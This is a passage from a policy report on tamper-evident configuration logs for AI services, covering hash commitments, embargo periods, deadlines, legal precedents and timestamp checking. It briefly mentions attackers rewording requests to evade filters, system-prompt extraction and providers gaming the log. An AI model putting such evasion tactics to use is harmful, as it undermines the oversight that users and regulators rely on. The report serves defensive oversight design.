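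The provider should instead choose a secret random value r, 32 bytes long, and log

c = SHA-256(r ‖ 0.80)

where ‖ again joins strings end to end. To test the guess 0.80, an outsider would need r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. When the month is over, the provider publishes r and 0.80, and anyone can recompute c. The provider can't pretend that the threshold was 0.90, because it would have to find another random value that gave the same hash with 0.90, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

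Each entry needs a new r. If the provider reused one, a return to 0.80 would produce the same hash, and outsiders would recognise it. Publishing r for one entry would also let outsiders work out all the other entries. The length of r must also be fixed. Otherwise, a provider that recorded thresholds as whole percentages could log a string ending in 780 and later claim that the setting was either 80 or 0, depending on where it said r ended.

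If the provider loses r, it can't prove what it logged, which might benefit a dishonest provider. A rule could require the provider to deposit r and the setting with an independent reviewer on the day it makes the entry.

For a long prompt, however, a plain hash would usually keep the text secret, because outsiders can't list every possibility. It would also let people check leaks. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback. If OpenAI had logged plain hashes, anyone could have checked whether his copies matched exactly. If the hashes had included a random value, people couldn't have checked until OpenAI published that value. A random value is still safer for a small edit to a prompt that outsiders already know, since they might guess the new wording.

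### Secrecy and embargoes

Some changes need secrecy. If a provider blocks a phrase that people have been using to get weapons advice and publishes the phrase the same day, those people can reword their requests. Software companies have long faced a similar problem with security flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately, and both keep quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maker prepares a fix. Apple's 90-day limit for publishing its server software allows a similar delay.

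An embargo on a software flaw can end once users have installed the fix, because the details are then of little use to attackers. A filter may never be completely fixed, since people can always try new wording, and a provider could use that as a reason to keep its rules secret forever. The log entry should therefore include the publication date from the start. For similar reasons, Hess and colleagues asked Meta for a maximum delay.

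Secrecy also protects less than providers might hope, because attackers can send test requests to see which ones the service refuses, and a system prompt can leak within days. Willison (2025) wrote about OpenAI's temporary prompt fix of April 2025 before the company explained it.

Providers can often publish part of a change without helping anyone evade it. For example, a provider might log that its malware filter became stricter on Monday but keep the blocked phrases secret for a month. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised customers release notes detailing its updates, even though its detection rules would also interest attackers. Many emergency changes, such as an instruction telling a model to stop flattering people, need no embargo because they are no use to an attacker.

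### Keeping exemptions rare

Staff with a faster route will be tempted to use it for ordinary work. CrowdStrike used its fast route for routine data collection, and Cloudflare used one to turn off a testing tool that had no effect on customers. Temporary measures can also outlast the emergency. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around it, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

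Log outages should rarely force a provider to serve an emergency fix before logging it. Suppose a provider needs two new emergency fixes a month and has two logs, each available 99% of the time, that share a tenth of their downtime. If emergencies begin at random moments, one will coincide with an outage of both logs about once in 39 years. With a single log, an emergency would coincide with an outage about once in four years. The real rate could be higher, because a cloud failure or an attack might cause both the emergency and the log outage. Even so, a provider that claimed an exemption for log outages every month would either have very unreliable logs or be misusing the rule.

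A fixed expiry date would stop an emergency change from becoming permanent by neglect. The provider would have, say, a week to make an ordinary log entry for the change or withdraw it. Simply switching off an expired fix could bring back the original harm, so the servers should move to a stricter, logged fallback instead. That fallback would probably annoy some users, which would give the provider a reason to make the entry on time.

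Emergency entries are marked, so monitors can count them and publish their share of all changes. At Claude Code's pace of about 45 releases a month, one emergency would be 2% of releases and 15 would be a third. A provider could lower its emergency count by combining several changes into one entry, so monitors should also count the settings changed. A high count should lead to questions rather than an automatic penalty, which might make staff hesitate to use the emergency route when people are in danger.

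Counts of emergency changes don't establish whether an emergency was real, and they leave out any change the provider never logged. An independent reviewer could check for both problems by reading the secret content within a few days and comparing the log with the provider's deployment records. The reviewer could also end an embargo early if publication would do no harm. CrowdStrike had two outside companies review its sensor code, but it chose them itself and hired them only after the 2024 crash. A reviewer of emergency changes should be in place before the first emergency, and the provider shouldn't be able to dismiss it over an unwelcome finding.

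## Setting and checking a deadline for each kind of change

A provider can log a change without immediately revealing its content, so a rule for configuration logs needs two deadlines. The commitment deadline is the time by which outsiders must be able to read an entry for the change, even if the entry holds only a hash. The disclosure deadline is the time by which the provider must publish the content behind that hash. Adding an entry to a fast log takes seconds and reveals little, so the commitment deadline can be strict for almost every change. The disclosure deadline has to vary because some of the content, though not most of it, would help attackers.

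### Choosing the two deadlines

One way to set a commitment deadline is to work back from how long changes last. If lifetimes follow the exponential pattern used earlier, with mean L, then a share e^(−D/L) of changes are still in force when their entries appear after a time D. For 90% of them to be in force,

D = L × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 L

A mean lifetime of 30 days gives a deadline of about three days, four days gives ten hours, and six hours gives 38 minutes.

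These deadlines are too long, because bad changes tend to end much sooner than the average change. A regulator who knew that prompts lasted a month on average might allow three days. xAI's unauthorised edit of May 2025 changed Grok's answers for only a few hours, so it would have ended long before its entry was due. Requiring an entry before the first user gets the change is safer and adds only seconds to a planned release.

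The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of change. Its deadlines come from this report's analysis, not from an existing standard. The lifetimes are rough estimates based on the incidents described earlier. The lifetime for thresholds is a guess, because the published prompt histories leave thresholds out.

| Kind of change | Typical lifetime | Reach | Cost of waiting for the log | Commit by | Disclose by | Main reason |
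|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Weeks or months, but hours or days for mistakes | Most users of one product | Low, since the old prompt still works | Before first use | First use | The text is ready by then and may leak anyway |
| Classifier threshold | Perhaps days to months | Few requests, but sensitive ones | Low if planned | Before first use | 7 days for a number, 30 days for blocked phrases | Details can help people evade the filter |
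| Routing and serving versions | Minutes to months | From under 1% of requests to all of them | Low if planned, high if servers are failing | Before first use for new rules, hourly for automatic shifts | With the entry | Automatic shifts are too frequent to log one by one |
| Weights or quantisation | Days to months | Everyone using that model | Very low, since the release takes hours or days | Before first use | First use for a description, no deadline for the weights | Users need to know that the model has changed |
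| Emergency patch | Hours to a week | Often everyone at once | High | Before first use if a log is working, otherwise within an hour | 7 days, or 30 days under an embargo | Waiting can prolong harm |

A provider has the finished text of a system prompt before deploying it, so publishing the text at the same moment takes little extra work. If the prompt lists phrases to block, that list should follow the rule for blocked phrases.

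An attacker who can't see the classifier's scores learns little from knowing that the threshold is 0.70. Someone with a similar classifier could use the number, though, by scoring requests privately and rewording those just above the threshold. Withholding the number for a week gives staff some time to watch how people respond to the change. A list of blocked phrases is useful to any attacker, so its embargo lasts a month. Both periods are judgements, and the independent reviewer proposed for embargoes could shorten or extend them. The first log entry should still include the filter's name and whether it became stricter or looser, so that a developer whose security questions are suddenly refused knows where to look.

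Routing needs a different approach because load balancers move traffic all day without anyone deciding on each move. The provider can log the routing rules before using them, then add an hourly summary of the share of requests each group of servers handled. During the routing fault of August 2025, such a summary could have shown the jump in Sonnet 4 requests going to Anthropic's long-input servers, even if nobody yet knew the requests were misrouted.

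Few providers of commercial models would publish their weights, so the disclosure deadline applies to a description of the change, such as "same model, now stored in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit". The log entry should also include a hash of the weights, so that an auditor with access to the servers can check which file is running. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes, and the provider can do it while copying the files to its servers.

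The one-hour allowance for emergencies is generous. A service handling 1,000 requests a second can give 3.6 million answers in that time before an emergency change is logged, so the allowance should apply only when no logged fallback is suitable and no approved log is accepting entries.

### One deadline or several

A single deadline for every change would be simple to audit, because a monitor would only have to compare two times and wouldn't need to judge what the change did. If high-risk changes instead needed an entry before first use and low-risk ones within seven days, the monitor would first have to decide whether the provider had classified the change correctly. The provider could also gain a week by calling a high-risk change low-risk.

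Even an honest provider would often put a change in the wrong risk class. Anthropic's engineers considered the load-balancing change of August 2025 routine, and weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the verbosity instruction of April 2026. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to have a subtle effect. All three changes could have been classed as low-risk, and the verbosity instruction would have been added and removed within the seven days. Deadlines based on expected harm therefore fail for changes whose effects surprise the provider, and outsiders most need to see those changes.

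A single deadline for both steps has its own problems. Publishing all content at first use would reveal blocked phrases while people were still trying to get around them, but if providers had 30 days for everything, they could keep an ordinary prompt secret for a month with no good reason.

The table avoids most of this by keeping the commitment deadline nearly uniform and varying mainly the disclosure deadline. A provider that misclassifies a change can then delay publishing its content, but outsiders still learn at once that something has changed. The classes also depend on which part of the service the provider edited, not on how much harm anyone expects, and a release system can identify that part from the file's location. A change without a class should get the shortest deadline.

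Providers could still exploit the boundaries between classes. A company that wanted to hide an instruction about a political topic could move it from the system prompt to a filter rule and keep it secret for up to 30 more days. An independent reviewer could check for this by reading a random sample of the secret entries. If 5% of them are in the wrong class, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. A sample of either size would probably miss a single important change that had been misclassified, so the reviewer should also read any secret entry that coincides with a burst of user complaints.

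### Grouping small edits

Providers will want to put small edits, such as corrected spelling or updated product names, into one entry. This keeps the log short but can remove detail that an investigator needs. If a provider makes ten edits during a day and logs them together in the evening, the entry shows the configurations before the first edit and after the last, but not the nine that users were served in between. If the entry also omits the order of the edits, an answer from that afternoon could have come from any of 1,024 combinations of the edits.

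Grouping changes into one entry also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. An entry that read "prompt improvements" would be no more useful than the phrase "other prompt changes" in Anthropic's account of its verbosity instruction, which doesn't list those changes.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, since deleting the three-letter word "not" from a rule reverses the rule. Providers should therefore group edits by when they take effect. Edits that reach users at the same moment can share a log entry, because nobody received one without the others. Edits released at different times need separate entries.

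A shared entry should still list each edit on its own line, with its own hash. A hundred hashes of 32 bytes take up 3.2 kilobytes, so there is no technical reason to leave them out. Separate hashes also let the provider publish 99 spelling corrections immediately while holding back one secret filter rule, which would delay the whole group if all the edits shared a single hash. Monitors can filter the list if it is too long.

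### Time limits in law and voluntary codes

Legislators have already set time limits for telling the public or the authorities about AI models and incidents. None of the limits below applies to a configuration log, but they show what periods legislators and companies have found workable.

California's limits come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The governor signed an amendment to the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

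The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under the code's safety chapter, companies write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office on each of their riskiest models (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025).

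| Rule | Event | Time limit | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public |
| California and New York | Material change to a large developer's safety framework | 30 days | The public |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | State emergency office |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that it happened | State financial regulator |
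| California and New York | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority |
| EU code | Update to a Model Report | Five business days after internal approval | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The rules for new models come closest to log-before-serve, because both states require a public report no later than deployment. But the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and only has to explain in its safety framework how it decides. The reports must cover matters such as intended uses and risk assessments, though neither state requires them to include the system prompt or filter settings.

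The EU code does include the system prompt. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish updating the Model Report before the change reaches the market. It then has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office access, so users can have the change for about a week before the regulator can read about it. The company can take up to 15 business days if the AI Office agrees that it is acting in good faith and it sends a shorter interim report first. Each update includes a dated list of changes to the report. The code requires only a summary for the public, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

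Anthropic's verbosity instruction probably wouldn't have triggered any of these rules. It made coding answers slightly worse, but it didn't injure anyone, and few people would call the result a substantially modified model.

The incident deadlines also start later than a log's would, because they run from when a company discovers an incident or learns of its model's role rather than from when users first encounter the fault. Anthropic took more than a week to trace the bug that repeatedly deleted Claude Code's reasoning, so even a 24-hour limit could have produced a report more than a week after release. Outsiders also can't easily check when a company became aware of an incident. New York makes that date harder to dispute by also starting the clock once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred.

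The EU code sets incident deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. Classifying by harm works better for incidents than for configuration changes, because the harm from an incident has usually occurred by the time a company has to classify it, whereas the company has to predict the harm from a change.

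The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest legal precedent for separate commitment and disclosure deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The early warning goes to authorities, though, so it doesn't help users the way a public log entry would.

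Both state laws let developers black out trade secrets and security details in published documents, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. A log could strengthen this rule if developers also used it to publish a hash of the original combined with a random value. They could not then rewrite the hidden passages undetected before an investigator asked for them.

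New York's law also allows the responsible office to consider additional publication requirements. The office might try to use that power to require a configuration log, but the law doesn't mention one. Congress may also limit what states can require. As of late November 2026, the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

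### Checking times that the provider writes

To check a commitment deadline, a monitor needs to know when the first user got the change and when the entry became public. Each entry should therefore have separate fields for the first-served time and the logged time. If the provider logs a change before serving it, the first entry can give only a planned release time, so the provider has to add a short second entry once the rollout begins.

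The provider runs the service and also writes both times. Suppose it started using the 0.70 malware threshold on Monday at 10:00 and submitted the entry on Wednesday at 15:00, as in the earlier example, and that the log publishes a checkpoint every minute. The provider could fill in the fields in three ways.

| What the provider does | First-served time in the log | Logged time in the log | What the log reveals |
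|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Monday 10:00 | Wednesday 15:00 | The entry is 53 hours late |
| Backdates the logged time | Monday 10:00 | Monday 09:59 | Monday's checkpoints don't cover the entry |
| Invents a later release | Wednesday 15:02 | Wednesday 15:00 | Nothing wrong |

Monitors can catch a backdated logged time only if they have reliable copies of Monday's checkpoints. The provider controls the clock that dates its checkpoints, so on Wednesday it could sign a checkpoint that covers the new entry and date it Monday. Witnesses prevent this if each adds the time from its own clock when it countersigns. If a witness countersigned a log of 412 entries on Monday at 10:00 and first saw entry 413 on Wednesday at 15:01, the provider can't claim to have shown the witness that entry by Monday. Two or three witnesses under different management would guard against a wrong clock or a dishonest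 witness. Their times would also have been better evidence than the entry timestamps that Ayer and Boneff disagreed about in 2026.

A witness's timestamp proves that a checkpoint existed by then. It doesn't show when the new threshold reached users, because the witness doesn't read the entries or use the chatbot.

The provider also needs to publish checkpoints on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed, so that monitors can distinguish a log with no new entries from a broken log or a provider that is withholding a checkpoint. At one checkpoint a minute, a monitor would collect 3,180 in the 53 hours between Monday's release and Wednesday's entry, all covering the same 412 entries. They would show that the log published nothing new in that time, and any gap in the series would itself be a breach. But the provider can still sign an unchanged checkpoint every minute while its servers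 run a threshold that it has never logged.

A monitor can measure lateness only to within the time between its polls. If it polls the log once a minute and finds a new entry at 10:01, the log could have published that entry at any time since the previous poll at 10:00. To prove a breach, the monitor must poll after the deadline and find no entry. If an entry is 15 seconds late, a monitor that polls every minute has a one-in-four chance of doing so. Four such monitors, with their polls staggered 15 seconds apart, would catch it. Any one of them would catch an entry that was more than a minute late.

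Monitors must also be able to reach the log. When Chrome was preparing to accept static logs in 2024, DeBlasio announced that it would later raise its availability requirements for the addresses monitors read from. A configuration log needs a similar rule, or a provider could meet its deadline with an entry that nobody could download.

These checks don't catch a provider that invents a later release time, because the times in its log are all consistent with each other. Outsiders need evidence from the service itself. A customer might have saved a refusal on Monday that the old threshold would not have produced, or a researcher's automatic test might have recorded a jump in refusals that day. Such evidence can contradict the provider's account, but a single odd answer proves little, because a model's answers vary and another part of the service could have changed.

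Hardware-signed attestation would give stronger evidence. Chan suggests that developers could plan for it so that outsiders can verify that the prompt in use matches the published one, though he warns that it might reduce performance. If the attested software also applied the threshold, a user's device could save Monday's signed report with the time from its own clock, which would show that the new threshold was already in use.

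The earliest saved report shows only that the change was first used no later than the time of that report. Suppose the provider applies the new threshold to 1% of 1,000 requests a second, and users' devices save one report in 10,000. That is ten requests a second, so the first saved report appears after about 17 minutes on average. Saved reports can therefore expose a release time that is wrong by two days, but they are too infrequent to check a one-minute deadline. To check that, an independent reviewer would have to compare the log with the provider's deployment records. The provider controls those records too, but to support a false release time it would have to alter the records of the rollout system and of every server that received the change.

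Disclosure deadlines are much easier to check. The period starts when a witness countersigns the checkpoint that covers the entry and ends when the content becomes public, so the provider controls neither time. If the provider promises in an entry of 1 March to publish the content within 30 days, any monitor can try to download it on 31 March and compare it with the hash.
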